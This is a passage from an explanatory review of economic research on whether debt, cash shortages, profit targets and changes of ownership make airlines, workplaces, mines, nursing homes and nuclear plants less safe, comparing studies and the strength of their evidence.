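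The effect could be even stronger among commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. The NTSB concluded in 1972 that their financial condition was "very closely related" to their safety, as Groff notes. But economists have had little chance to measure this because commuter airlines lacked reliable financial records, as Rose explained.

New airlines were another concern after deregulation, and their record is mixed. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins calculated that from 1979 to 1986 a passenger's risk of death was 1 in 870,000 flights on new jet airlines and 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. But only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal crash on a domestic flight, one each. When researchers counted all accidents, the new airlines did no worse. Evans found that they had fewer than half as many as comparable established airlines, and thought this might be because regulators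 were watching them more closely.

### Other signs of financial trouble

*Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997), a study of Canadian airlines, argues that operating margin is a flawed measure of financial health because an airline can raise its margin by neglecting safety, as long as it has no accidents. The invented airline did this when it postponed its overhaul and turned a margin of −2.8 percent into 1.4 percent. But this flaw should make careless airlines look profitable, which would hide the link that Rose found, so it is very unlikely to have created that link.

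Dionne and colleagues measured debt instead, and their results were mixed. Among small airlines, more profitable ones had more accidents, the opposite of what Rose found. Airlines that spent more on maintenance per departure also had fewer accidents. These findings may be connected, since a small airline that cuts maintenance can become both more profitable and more dangerous. If so, profit is an unreliable measure of financial strain, and the result for small airlines is weak evidence that strain is harmless.

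Bond ratings avoid some of this trouble, because rating agencies try to judge whether a firm will be able to pay its debts. *Financial health and airline safety* (Noronha and Singal, 2004) compared airlines' ratings with their later accidents and incidents. Airlines rated one full letter higher were 10 percent less likely to have a mishap. Groff points out that only the largest airlines issue bonds, so this is evidence of a link among the airlines for which Rose found almost none.

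However, Noronha and Singal compared airlines with one another, not each airline with itself over time, so good managers could explain both the high ratings and the low accident rates.

*How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2011) has the most careful measure of financial distress, though it studies baggage and delays rather than accidents. It estimates the probability of default of 21 American airlines from 1997 to 2008, using their debts and the value and volatility of their shares. At a 60 percent risk of default, an airline mishandled 7.7 bags per 1,000 passengers, compared with 5.8 for the same airline at no risk, and its late flights arrived 65 minutes late on average instead of 52.

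Lost bags and late flights can also drive customers away and push an airline towards bankruptcy. To separate cause from effect, Phillips and Sertsios looked for something that raises the risk of default without directly affecting service. They chose the share of an airline's assets that lenders could recover if it closed. An airline that has bought many aircraft on credit has a lot of these assets, but also debts that become dangerous when business turns bad. The results depend on this choice, because the effects were smaller and could have been due to chance when the economists simply compared default risk with service.

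Distressed airlines also charged about 28 percent less than healthy ones. An airline doesn't need cash to cut fares, so Phillips and Sertsios doubted that a lack of cash explained the whole pattern. They preferred the theory that owners near bankruptcy seek quick revenue because lenders will bear much of the later loss.

Service improved once airlines went bankrupt. Under Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts, mishandled bags fell to 5.3 per 1,000 passengers and the average delay of a late flight fell to 43 minutes. During this period, most payments to creditors stop, and managers have to convince a judge and their customers that the airline has a future. If safety follows the same pattern, airlines are more dangerous in the months before bankruptcy than during it.

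Safety may not follow the same pattern as baggage handling. Passengers notice a lost bag immediately but can't see a worn part, so a struggling airline might be more tempted to save money on the part. However, government inspectors check parts and not bags, which might discourage the airline from doing so.

Nearly all of these studies used North American data. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (2024) uses an international sample of 372 airlines and considers corporate governance (how owners and boards control managers) as well as financial health.

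### Most accidents close to the profit target

Most of these researchers looked for a steady rise or fall in accidents as finances improve. Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found instead that accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its target. Brigham Young University, where he worked, reports that an accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which results departed from the target, in either direction. By this estimate, an airline 30 percent above or below its target would be about 20 percent less likely to have an accident than one right on it.

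Madsen attributes this pattern to people taking risks, often without realising it, to meet a goal that is within reach. An airline far above its target doesn't need to take the risk, and one far below gains little from it. He analysed 915 accidents, some as minor as a baggage cart hitting a parked plane, and found the same pattern when he repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents.

A hump could explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. Suppose the risk of an accident is 100 at the target and 80 well above or well below it. If most airlines in a study are at or above their targets, higher profit will go with fewer accidents, as Rose found. If most are at or below their targets, higher profit will go with more accidents, as Dionne and colleagues found among small airlines. If the mixture is even, the study will find no relationship, as Golbe did. To confirm this explanation,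 someone would need to find the same hump in the older data.

Madsen's study is better evidence about market pressure than about distress, because it measured an airline's results against its own recent past. An airline that loses money every year can be close to both its target and bankruptcy, while one that has just fallen far short of its target may still have plenty of money. The relative safety of his worst performers is therefore weak evidence that distress is harmless. Inspectors may also watch failing airlines more closely, which would make them look safer than their finances alone would suggest.

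Groff reviewed the research in 2008, before Madsen's study, and judged that the findings conflicted and that no financial measure reliably predicted safety problems. Financial measures are also hard to interpret. More flights can bring in more profit while exposing an airline to more risk. A rise in maintenance spending may mean that an airline has become more careful or that its planes are in worse condition.

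Lower earnings could raise accident rates on average and still be of little use for predicting which airline will crash next. If a bad financial year raises an airline's accident rate by 10 percent, most airlines that have a bad year will have no more accidents than usual.

### When every airline is short of money

A recession or a rise in fuel prices can hurt every airline at once. In her 1987 paper, Rose used data from 1956 to 1984 to test whether the whole industry had more accidents after a year of low profits. She found no increase. If anything, accidents were slightly rarer after bad years, but the estimate was too imprecise to mean much. Yearly totals gave her fewer than 30 observations, and they also hide differences between airlines. If half the industry gains ten points of profit margin and the other half loses ten, the average hardly changes, and any extra accidents at the losing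 airlines will largely be offset by fewer accidents at the others.

Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, used monthly data instead, covering 1,628 accidents and serious incidents at American airlines from June 1990 to December 2014. Fuel makes up 20 to 30 percent of an airline's operating costs, and airlines cannot easily pass a price rise on to passengers. When fuel became 10 percent more expensive, accidents and incidents were 8 to 9 percent higher three months later. At the typical rate of five a month, that is almost one more every two months. Accidents were also more common when interest rates were higher and the stock market was more volatile, but industrial production had no clear effect.

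The fuel result is less reliable than it looks, because it appears only at a delay of three months. In the same month and after one month, higher fuel prices were associated with slightly fewer accidents, and after two months there was no effect. Stamolampros suggested that airlines take time to adjust, partly because many of them fix their fuel prices in advance. That is plausible, but the effect should then build up gradually. The findings for interest rates and the stock market are more reliable, since they appear at every delay up to three months.

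Stamolampros tested two explanations for how economic strain might cause accidents: managers might cut safety, or worried employees might make more mistakes. He used airlines' violations of workplace safety rules and employees' online reviews as proxies for managers' decisions and morale, respectively. Violations per inspection rose after fuel prices and interest rates increased, and these violations predicted accidents. Employee satisfaction did not predict accidents.

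This favours the explanation that managers are responsible, but the comparison used 286 months of violations and only 80 months of reviews. Workplace violations are also an indirect sign of how well an airline maintains its aircraft. Expensive fuel could lead to both more violations and more accidents without one causing the other.

The two industry-wide studies don't flatly contradict each other, because Rose looked at average profits over whole years, mostly when the government controlled fares, while Stamolampros looked at sudden changes in costs in a competitive market. But the evidence that financial strain causes accidents is weaker for the industry as a whole than for individual small airlines.

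Accident rates could fall for decades even if low profits cause accidents, because technology had a much larger effect over time. Rose found that the industry's accident rate fell by about 6.4 percent a year between 1955 and 1986. She credited most of the improvement to better aircraft and aviation technology, including radar, jet aircraft, landing aids and flight simulators. A 7.6-point drop in an airline's margin raises its accident rate by about 7 percent, which offsets roughly one year of that improvement. Over ten years at the same pace, an airline's accident rate would fall by about 47 percent if its margin held steady and by about 43 percent if its margin dropped by 7.6 points.

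## Does debt make firms less safe in other industries?

Most economic studies of finances and safety in factories, shops, mines and trucking firms suggest that people are somewhat more likely to get hurt when a firm owes more or loses cash. However, one study of workplace inspections found fewer safety violations at indebted firms.

### Injuries at 25,000 American workplaces

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys workplaces each year about injuries that needed more than first aid. Cohn and Wardlaw matched these records to the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces. Their data cover 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms from 2002 to 2009. The workplaces averaged about four injuries a year for every 100 employees.

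They then compared each of the 7,918 workplaces that the survey covered more than once with itself in different years, and removed changes that affected a whole industry or state in a given year. If a firm's debt rose from 23 percent of its assets, the average, to 45 percent, an increase of one standard deviation, injuries at its workplaces the next year would be higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate. A workplace with 1,000 employees would have about 44 injuries instead of 41.

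This effect is modest but larger than existing estimates of how much injuries change when federal inspectors penalise a workplace. The effect was slightly larger, at 6.5 percent, for injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day, and 7.7 percent for all injuries in industries that rely heavily on buildings and machinery.

The timing supports the idea that debt comes before injuries. Injuries were higher one and two years after a firm's debt was high, but they had no clear relationship with its debt in the same year or in later years. If injuries were costing firms money and forcing them to borrow, debt should have risen after the injuries.

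The results for cash are less supportive, because the link between more cash and fewer injuries disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Perhaps a busy year brings in cash but also overtime and inexperienced recruits, which cause injuries and offset the benefit of the cash. They considered their evidence at this stage "far from conclusive" and turned to cash-flow shocks.

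### Three sudden changes in cash

In 2004 Congress let American companies bring home foreign profits at a one-time tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent, and they brought back $312 billion. Cohn and Wardlaw paired 949 workplaces whose owners had earned foreign profits with similar workplaces whose owners had not. Before the tax holiday, injury rates in the two groups had moved almost identically. Afterwards, the injury rate in the first group fell relative to the second by about 2.4 percent of the average rate.

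Indebted firms accounted for most of this fall. The estimates imply almost no change at a firm whose debt was a tenth of its assets, and a fall of about 10 percent at one whose debt was half its assets. That makes sense if extra cash mainly helps firms that cannot easily borrow more.

The second change was a loss of cash. From August 2007 until the end of 2008, firms found it very hard to replace old loans with new ones, so those with large debts falling due had to find the money elsewhere. They had set the repayment dates before anyone expected a crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw compared 575 workplaces whose owners had a lot of debt due within a year with 575 whose owners had less. In 2008, the injury rate in the first group rose relative to the second by about 2.8 percent of the average rate.

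This comparison is less convincing because the two groups were not very similar. About 59 percent of the workplaces with a lot of debt due were in consumer industries, compared with 21 percent of the others, and the two groups' injury rates had already been moving differently. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore matched the workplaces again on one characteristic at a time, including their earlier injury trend. Injuries rose in all 12 comparisons, and only one of the increases was small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

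Their third test used the price of oil, which climbed from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008 and then fell to the $40s in 2009. A high price gives an oil producer extra cash that it can spend on its other businesses. At those other businesses, injuries fell by about 2 percent of the average rate for each doubling of the oil price. But there were only 150 such workplaces, belonging to 19 firms, and the main estimate shrank and could have been due to chance when the economists identified oil companies more narrowly.

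Cohn and Wardlaw's headline figures, an 8.4 to 11.9 percent change in injuries, are larger because they are for a one-standard-deviation change in a firm's yearly cash flow, or about 15 percent of its assets. The tax holiday and the credit crisis were each less than a third that size, so the figures depend on the assumption that a much bigger shock would have a proportionally bigger effect. They also depend on the assumption that firms could use all their recent foreign profits and could not renew any of the debt that fell due in 2008.

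Any one of the three results could have another cause, but it is hard to think of a single cause, other than money, that would reduce injuries at multinationals after 2004, raise them in 2008 at firms with loans to repay, and reduce them at oil companies' other businesses when oil became expensive. The three tests are the best evidence so far that a shortage of cash makes workplaces more dangerous. The evidence is weaker for serious injuries, which were too rare in these small samples to give clear results.

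Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a firm's market value was lower after a year with many injuries, a difference of roughly $99,000 per injury. If injuries cost firms this much, some firms that cut safety spending were probably passing up worthwhile investments, as the theory of financing constraints predicts. But bad management could cause both the injuries and the low value.

### Fewer violations at indebted firms

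Golbe and Filer, in *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, reached the opposite conclusion about debt. They used 5,492 inspections by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) or equivalent state agencies, covering 793 plants in 13 American industries between 1972 and 1987. They counted serious violations, which pose a significant and immediate threat to workers. About 70 percent of the inspections found none.

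Among firms with operating margins between 0 and 10 percent, the estimates imply that a firm with 22 percentage points more debt relative to its market value has about 10 percent fewer serious violations at its plants. The difference is about 14 percent among firms making losses, and small enough to be chance among the most profitable firms.

Golbe and Filer suggested that pressure from lenders may discipline managers, especially when bankruptcy is close. This would explain why the link was strongest at firms that were losing money.

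However, a profit margin five percentage points higher was associated with about a sixth fewer serious violations, and the direction was the same in every industry that could be tested separately. So the study is evidence against the idea that debt makes firms careless, but it suggests that struggling firms are less safe.

The debt result depends heavily on the statistical method. When Golbe and Filer compared all the plants, profitable firms with more debt had more violations, but they had fewer once the model allowed each plant its own usual level of violations. Golbe and Filer concluded that indebted firms tend to own plants that are prone to violations for other reasons. But their model uses random effects, which assumes that a plant's usual level is unrelated to its owner's debt, so their own conclusion casts doubt on the method. Firm or plant fixed effects do not need this assumption,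 and Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the study lacks them.

A firm can also have fewer violations but more injuries. Suppose a factory short of money installs a missing guard on a press but cancels its heavy-lifting training. An inspector will find one fewer violation, but more workers will hurt their backs. OSHA's safety standards deal mainly with machinery and procedures, and many common accidents have little to do with them. In 2012, falls on level ground caused about 20 percent of American workplace injuries, and overexertion in lifting or lowering caused 14 percent.

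Debt may even encourage this kind of substitution. Golbe and Filer cite a theory that indebted firms prefer equipment to other inputs because lenders can check that it exists and seize it if the firm defaults. Since lenders can't seize something like a training course, an indebted firm might meet the standards by buying equipment while spending less on precautions that would prevent more injuries.

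Inspectors also see only part of what happens. OSHA and the state agencies visited fewer than 1.2 percent of workplaces in 2012. In Golbe and Filer's data, 59 percent of inspections followed a complaint, usually from a worker, so the number of recorded violations depends partly on who complains. Golbe and Filer suspected that unions sometimes used complaints to harass employers.

### When a firm breaks the terms of its loan

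If lenders make firms more careful, safety should improve when lenders gain power. Many loans contain covenants, conditions the borrower must keep meeting. For example, a lender may require that a firm's short-term assets stay at least 1.2 times its short-term debts. If the ratio falls to 1.19, the lender can demand early repayment, raise the interest rate or insist on cuts, even though the firm is barely weaker than one at 1.21.

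*Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) used this threshold to study 2,049 American firms from 2000 to 2017. Firms averaged 0.31 recorded health and safety violations a year. In the year after breaking a covenant, they had about 0.07 more, an increase of 22 percent. Among firms within 20 percent of the threshold on either side, the increase was 25 percent.

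This is fairly strong evidence that pressure from lenders can harm safety, because firms just above and just below a threshold should be similar. They may still differ, since a manager determined to avoid a breach can sometimes adjust the accounts to stay above the threshold. The study also compares different firms in the same industry rather than comparing each firm with itself.

Chatterjee and colleagues also counted mainly violations, so the choice of safety measure cannot fully explain why their result differs from Golbe and Filer's. As a check, they looked at workplaces in dangerous industries and found that injury rates were also higher after a breach. Both studies could be right if debt makes managers careful while they can still avoid trouble, but leads them to cut costs once lenders have more power over the firm. No one has tested this directly.

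The increase in violations was clear at firms with high debt and at firms without a credit rating, which usually find it harder to borrow elsewhere. It was not clear in the quarter of firms that were most unionised, and Chatterjee and colleagues concluded that unions protect workers from creditors' cost-cutting. That is plausible, but the estimates for more and less unionised firms are close enough that the difference could easily be due to chance.

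### Deaths in Chinese coal mines

Firms may hide injuries or argue about what counts as one, but deaths are harder to dispute. Nie and Zhao (2015), in *Financial Leverage and Employee Death*, collected official reports of 1,531 accidents that killed 2,814 people at Chinese coal-mining firms from 2001 to 2006. They matched these to the firms' accounts, producing 22,076 yearly records. A ten-percentage-point increase in a firm's debt ratio was associated with about 4.3 percent more deaths. An earlier draft, *Leverage and Employee Death*, put the figure at 3 percent, using a slightly larger sample.

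Before 2005, a mining company that caused a death paid at most 80,000 yuan (about $10,000) in compensation and a fine of at most 150,000 yuan. A typical firm had about three deaths for every million tonnes of coal, and these cost it less than 1 percent of its gross profit on that coal. Deaths were therefore unlikely to have forced firms into debt. The low penalties also gave firms little reason to prevent deaths, much as a firm too poor to pay for the harm it does has less reason to take care, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

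Nie and Zhao argue that debt leaves mines with less money for safety equipment. They had no figures for safety spending, so they used investment in productive equipment per worker instead. Firms with more debt invested less, and firms that invested less had more deaths. But when they analyzed debt and investment together, the effect of debt stayed about the same. If lower investment were the main reason indebted mines were more dangerous, the effect of debt should have shrunk.

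When Nie and Zhao looked at deaths per thousand employees instead of total deaths, the link with debt was only marginally significant. They also found no clear link among the most indebted quarter of firms, where theories about debt predict the greatest danger. State ownership may partly explain this, since state-owned mines tended to have more debt and may have expected the government to rescue them.

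When Nie and Zhao compared each firm with itself over time, the estimate rose to about 12 percent more deaths for a ten-point increase in debt. This supports the direction of the effect, but the method could use only firms with at least one death, which excluded about 90 percent of the data.

### Recalls, trucks, trains and nuclear plants

Debt may endanger customers as well as workers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To test whether a shortage of cash was the cause, they used two events that suddenly reduced cash flow in particular industries. They also found that firms with more debt due when the financial crisis began had more recalls,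 which resembles Cohn and Wardlaw's result for injuries.

A recall shows that a product was faulty and that someone noticed the fault and acted. A firm short of money might put off an expensive recall. If so, the study understates how many more faulty products indebted firms sell.

The effect of debt may depend on whether lenders can make borrowers repay. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, a study of China and the United States, reports that debt helped firms perform better in product markets in China, where lenders had little power to enforce repayment. A firm that can delay repayment has less need to raise cash by cutting quality. This explanation fits the most indebted Chinese mines, but not the other mines, where more debt was associated with more deaths.

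Several older studies compared firms' finances with their safety records. T. Randolph Beard studied American trucking companies in 1992 and, as Cohn and Wardlaw report, found that companies with a higher share value had fewer violations in roadside inspections. This evidence is useful because roadside inspectors see trucks in use. But well-run companies may have both safer trucks and more valuable shares.

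Golbe and Filer describe two more studies. In a 1983 study of American railroads in the 1960s, Golbe found that those in financial difficulty had weaker safety records. In 1989, Jonathan Feinstein used bond ratings to measure the financial strength of nuclear plant owners and found no evidence that economic incentives affected safety. Strict regulation could explain this, or the effect could have been too small to detect.

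### What firms seem to cut first

Few firms record what they spend on safety, so no one has observed the order in which they cut it. Safety practitioners told Cohn and Wardlaw that tight budgets were an important obstacle to their work and that individual workplaces may cut safety spending to meet short-term cost targets.

Firms in debt seem to cut staff early. Chatterjee and colleagues cite research showing that firms cut about 10 percent of their employees in the year after they break a covenant. The remaining workers may then have to work faster or do jobs they don't know well. Firms also reduce investment in buildings and equipment after a breach, as the indebted Chinese mines did.

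*Running on Empty?* found that heavily indebted American supermarkets ran out of products more often, apparently because they were saving cash to pay their lenders. Empty shelves aren't a safety problem, but they can lose a store sales immediately and drive customers away later. If a firm will accept losses that quick and visible, it may be even more willing to skip maintenance that probably won't matter this year.

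The evidence suggests that firms first cut staff time and spending they can postpone, such as new equipment. Training and supervision are probably vulnerable too, because their benefits come slowly and inspectors can't easily see when they are missing. Equipment required by law may be safer from cuts, at least where inspectors enforce the rules. But these conclusions rest on indirect signs, and the injury studies can't separate the effects of cancelled training from those of worn-out machines.

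### How the studies compare

The table gives the results for each industry. The last column rates how well each study separates the effect of money from other differences between firms.

| Study | Industry | Measure of strain | Safety measure | Size of effect | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Most US industries | Debt divided by assets | Injuries per hour worked | 5.6% more with 22 points more debt | Moderate |
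| Cohn and Wardlaw | Most US industries | Three cash-flow shocks | Injuries per hour worked | About 2–3% fewer after a gain in cash, or more after a loss | Fairly strong, though the credit-crisis groups differed |
| Golbe and Filer | 13 US industries | Long-term debt relative to market value | Serious violations | About 10% fewer with 22 points more debt, at modestly profitable firms | Weak, because the sign depends on the method |
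| Golbe and Filer | 13 US industries | Operating margin | Serious violations | About a sixth fewer with 5 points more margin | Weak to moderate |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | US firms outside finance | Broken loan covenant | Recorded violations | 22–25% more over the next year | Fairly strong |
| Nie and Zhao | Chinese coal mining | Debt divided by assets | Deaths | 4.3% more with 10 points more debt | Weak to moderate |
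| Kini and colleagues | Firms that recall products | Debt and risk of distress | Recalls | More frequent and more severe | Fairly strong on direction |
| Beard | US trucking | Share value | Roadside violations | Fewer at more valuable companies | Weak |
| Golbe | US railroads | Financial difficulty | Safety record | Worse at troubled firms | Weak |
| Feinstein | US nuclear power | Bond ratings | Plant safety | None found | Weak |

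## Do profit targets and new owners affect safety?

Even a firm with plenty of cash may cut safety to reach the profit that investors expect, so the evidence on debt and cash shortages doesn't settle how market pressure affects safety. Researchers have found that injuries are more common at firms that narrowly reach their profit targets. They have also studied workplaces that change owners, and found that new owners made some safer and others more dangerous.

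### Reaching a forecast by a cent or two

Analysts forecast how much a publicly traded company will earn per share each quarter, and investors may react sharply if it earns less. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22 percent when it missed a forecast by one cent. For a company with 100 million shares, one cent a share is only $1 million of profit. Managers might save that much by cancelling some training and putting off a few repairs.

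Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared American companies' earnings with their injury records from 2002 to 2011. They sorted 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies into four groups, based on whether the company beat the earnings forecast by more than two cents a share, met it or beat it by up to two cents, just missed it, or missed it by a lot. They suspected the companies that met or just beat the forecast, because earlier research had shown that such companies often adjust their spending or accounts to do so.

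About 1 in 24 employees at the suspect companies had a recorded injury each year, compared with 1 in 27 at the others. After Caskey and Ozel accounted for other differences between the companies and their workplaces, the injury rate was about 12 percent higher at the suspect companies, with estimates ranging from 5 to 15 percent. Madsen similarly found that airlines had the most accidents when their profits were close to target.

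Companies that just missed their forecasts had presumably been under similar pressure but had lower injury rates, which suggests that the steps managers took to reach the forecast caused the extra injuries. The difference probably isn't due to busy years raising both profits and injuries, because companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should then have had high injury rates too. The companies may still have differed in ways that the data don't capture.

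Caskey and Ozel found signs of both heavier workloads and lower spending. Employees at the suspect companies produced more, and a 10 percent rise in output per employee went with about 1 percent more injuries there than at other companies. That difference is too small to explain much of the 12 percent gap unless workloads were far heavier. Injuries were also higher where the suspect companies had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which managers can easily reduce. Discretionary spending is only a rough guide to safety spending because it includes a lot of selling and administrative costs.

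The pattern was weaker where managers had more to lose from injuries. Among the suspect companies, injury rates were about 6.4 percent lower where unions were stronger and 4.8 percent lower in states where employers paid high premiums for injury insurance, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. Companies that relied on government contracts also had fewer injuries, probably because a bad safety record can disqualify a bidder.

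UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes three later studies that found similar behaviour. In one, companies close to their forecasts released 15 percent more toxic substances. In another, they were nearly 14 percent more likely to underpay workers illegally. In the third, workplaces that managers could easily reach from headquarters usually had fewer violations, but they had more when the managers were under pressure to meet a forecast, which suggests the pressure came from senior management. However, these studies used Caskey and Ozel's method of identifying companies under pressure, so they would share any flaw in it.

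A tax rise can add to the pressure, because it lowers the profit a company reports. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) studied 13 tax increases and 20 tax cuts by American states. Injuries rose by about 6 percent in the year after an increase, or by 9.4 percent compared with workplaces just across the state border. The effect was strongest at several kinds of company, including those that barely met their forecasts. Tax cuts brought no comparable drop in injuries, so companies apparently did not spend the extra money on safety. The tax holiday that Cohn and Wardlaw studied did reduce injuries, but mainly at indebted firms, which probably needed the cash more.

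### Private-equity buyouts

When private-equity firms buy listed companies, they take them off the stock market. If pressure from the stock market leads managers to cut safety, a buyout should make a company safer. But the firms raise money from investors, usually borrow much more, and aim to sell the company at a profit some years later, so the debt and the planned sale put new financial pressure on managers.

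*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied 395 workplaces at 114 listed American companies that private-equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. It matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. From the four years before the buyout to the four years after it, yearly injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees relative to the comparison group. That is 11 to 15 percent of the earlier rate, or about four fewer injuries a year at an average workplace with 448 employees.

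Safety inspectors who arrived unannounced also found serious violations 22 to 29 percent less often, relative to similar workplaces. This suggests that the drop in reported injuries didn't happen only because new owners discouraged workers from reporting them. The companies cut staff by about 13 percent, but the cuts were larger at workplaces that already had few injuries, so the companies were not simply getting rid of dangerous jobs. One retailer, Garden Ridge Pottery, cut its administrative staff from 350 to 60.

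Several findings suggest that relief from market pressure helped reduce injuries. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and at companies whose shareholders traded often. They did not clearly fall at 108 workplaces that had already been privately owned, although a sample this small could easily miss a change. A former private-equity executive said that new owners sometimes planned for lower profits in the first two years, adding that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment".

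Private-equity executives have an obvious interest in saying this. Many of those Cohn and colleagues interviewed also described closer monitoring of operations, which could reduce injuries even if market pressure had never been the problem. Injuries fell less where a buyout added more debt. That estimate is imprecise but consistent with earlier evidence that debt makes workplaces less safe. In these buyouts, other changes seem to have outweighed the effect of the debt.

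The opposite happened in nursing homes. NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021) reports that private equity owned less than 1 percent of skilled nursing homes in 2005 and 9 percent in 2015. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied the results using the records of patients on Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains that the researchers could separate the effect of private equity from that of profit-seeking in general because most other nursing homes also aim to make a profit.

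Nursing homes took in healthier patients after private equity bought them, which could make a dangerous home look safe. After correcting for this, Gupta and colleagues estimated that private-equity ownership raised the death rate by 11 percent. The estimate applies only to patients whose choice of home the method could treat as random. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase at 10 percent, counting deaths during a short stay and in the 90 days afterwards. It estimated that private-equity ownership had caused 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years, or about 1,700 a year.

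Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards both fell, which helps to explain the deaths. Patients were also 50 percent more likely to take antipsychotic drugs, which are risky for older people and may have substituted for nurses' attention. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an advocacy group, cites figures from the 2021 version showing that after a buyout, interest payments rose by about 325 percent and lease payments by 75 percent, while cash on hand fell by 38 percent. The homes therefore had both more financial strain and more demanding owners, and the study can't fully separate their effects.

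The evidence on hospitals is mixed. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* cites a 2023 study by Kannan, Bruch and Song, which found that complications such as falls and infections rose by 25.4 percent among Medicare patients at hospitals that private equity had bought, compared with other hospitals. But *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, a study of more than 21 million Medicare patients with five serious conditions, found that the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack was 1.4 percentage points lower after a purchase, with no significant differences for the other four conditions.

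Both findings could be correct. Preventing falls and infections takes constant attention from nurses, while surviving a heart attack may depend more on specialists and equipment. Private equity also seems to have done little harm in family medicine. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in how often patients needed hospital care after private equity bought their doctors' practices, and slightly fewer emergency visits.

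### Nuclear plants that had to compete

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that these companies would neglect safety to save money.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared nuclear reactors that were sold with those that regulated utilities kept. After the sales, the sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that indicate a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The sold reactors also ran more of the time, and their output rose by about ten percentage points, which could have led to more accidents.

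Hausman thinks the new owners maintained their plants better because shutdowns cost them so much. Suppose a reactor sells 24,000 megawatt-hours a day at $40 each. A two-week shutdown loses about $13 million in sales and saves little on fuel, so it is well worth spending $1 million on maintenance to prevent one. A utility whose regulated prices cover its costs has less reason to prevent shutdowns.

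Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, disputed the finding that safety improved. They reanalyzed the data on emergency shutdowns, correcting what they considered errors of method, and found a much smaller effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer distinguishable from chance. Hausman responded in a published comment. Neither study found that safety got worse, but no one can directly measure whether the sales changed the risk of a catastrophe.

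### Joining the stock market

Listing on a stock exchange could improve or weaken a company's safety. A listed company can raise money more easily, and journalists and regulators may watch it more closely. But its shareholders know less about daily operations than a private owner does, so its managers may be tempted to cut safety work that investors can't see. Which effect is stronger matters for AI developers too, now that they have begun to sell shares to the public.

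*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) examines 4,257 American coal mines between 1985 and 2018, comparing each mine with itself under private and listed ownership. When a listed company bought a mine, or the mine's owner went public, the mine produced about 13 percent more coal per hour of work. Inspectors found 57 percent more violations that they thought unlikely to cause an accident, but there was no clear increase in more dangerous violations.

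Managers might behave this way if they wanted to save money without causing an accident that investors would notice. Each lapse is unlikely to do harm, but many together make a death more likely. Gilje and Wittry estimated that listed ownership added 0.097 deaths per mine per year, or about one death a year for every ten mines.

An effect that large can't apply to listed mines in general, because they averaged only 0.044 deaths a year in total. The mines that changed owners may have been unusually dangerous, or a few bad accidents may have inflated the estimate. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because violations also rose and neither deaths nor violations had been clearly rising beforehand.

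Gilje and Wittry also compared what shareholders gained and lost. The extra coal was worth about $3.2 million a year at an average mine. A fatal accident reduced the owner's market value by $31.6 million on average, so 0.097 extra deaths would cost shareholders about $3.1 million a year. Listed owners seem to have taken almost exactly as much risk as was profitable, but this match may be a coincidence, because the calculation relies on the doubtful estimate of deaths and ignores any other costs of producing more coal.

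The rise in violations and output appeared only in years when coal prices fell. A private owner knows that low prices have hurt profits, but outside shareholders may blame the manager, which gives the manager a stronger reason to increase output. A shortage of cash is a less likely explanation, because private mines faced the same prices and generally have more trouble raising money.

Inspection also mattered more to listed companies. When the mine safety regulator closed or moved offices, some mines ended up at least 60 miles further from their inspectors. Violations and output then rose at the mines owned by listed companies, but not at those owned by private companies. Private owners may have cared more about their workers or their standing in the community, which would fit the finding that listing made a difference only at mines within about 105 miles of the owner's headquarters.

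A broader study, *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022), reached the opposite conclusion. It found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones, and attributed this to scrutiny. Regulators made more non-routine inspections of listed companies and fined them more heavily for violations. The media also paid more attention to their safety. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones.

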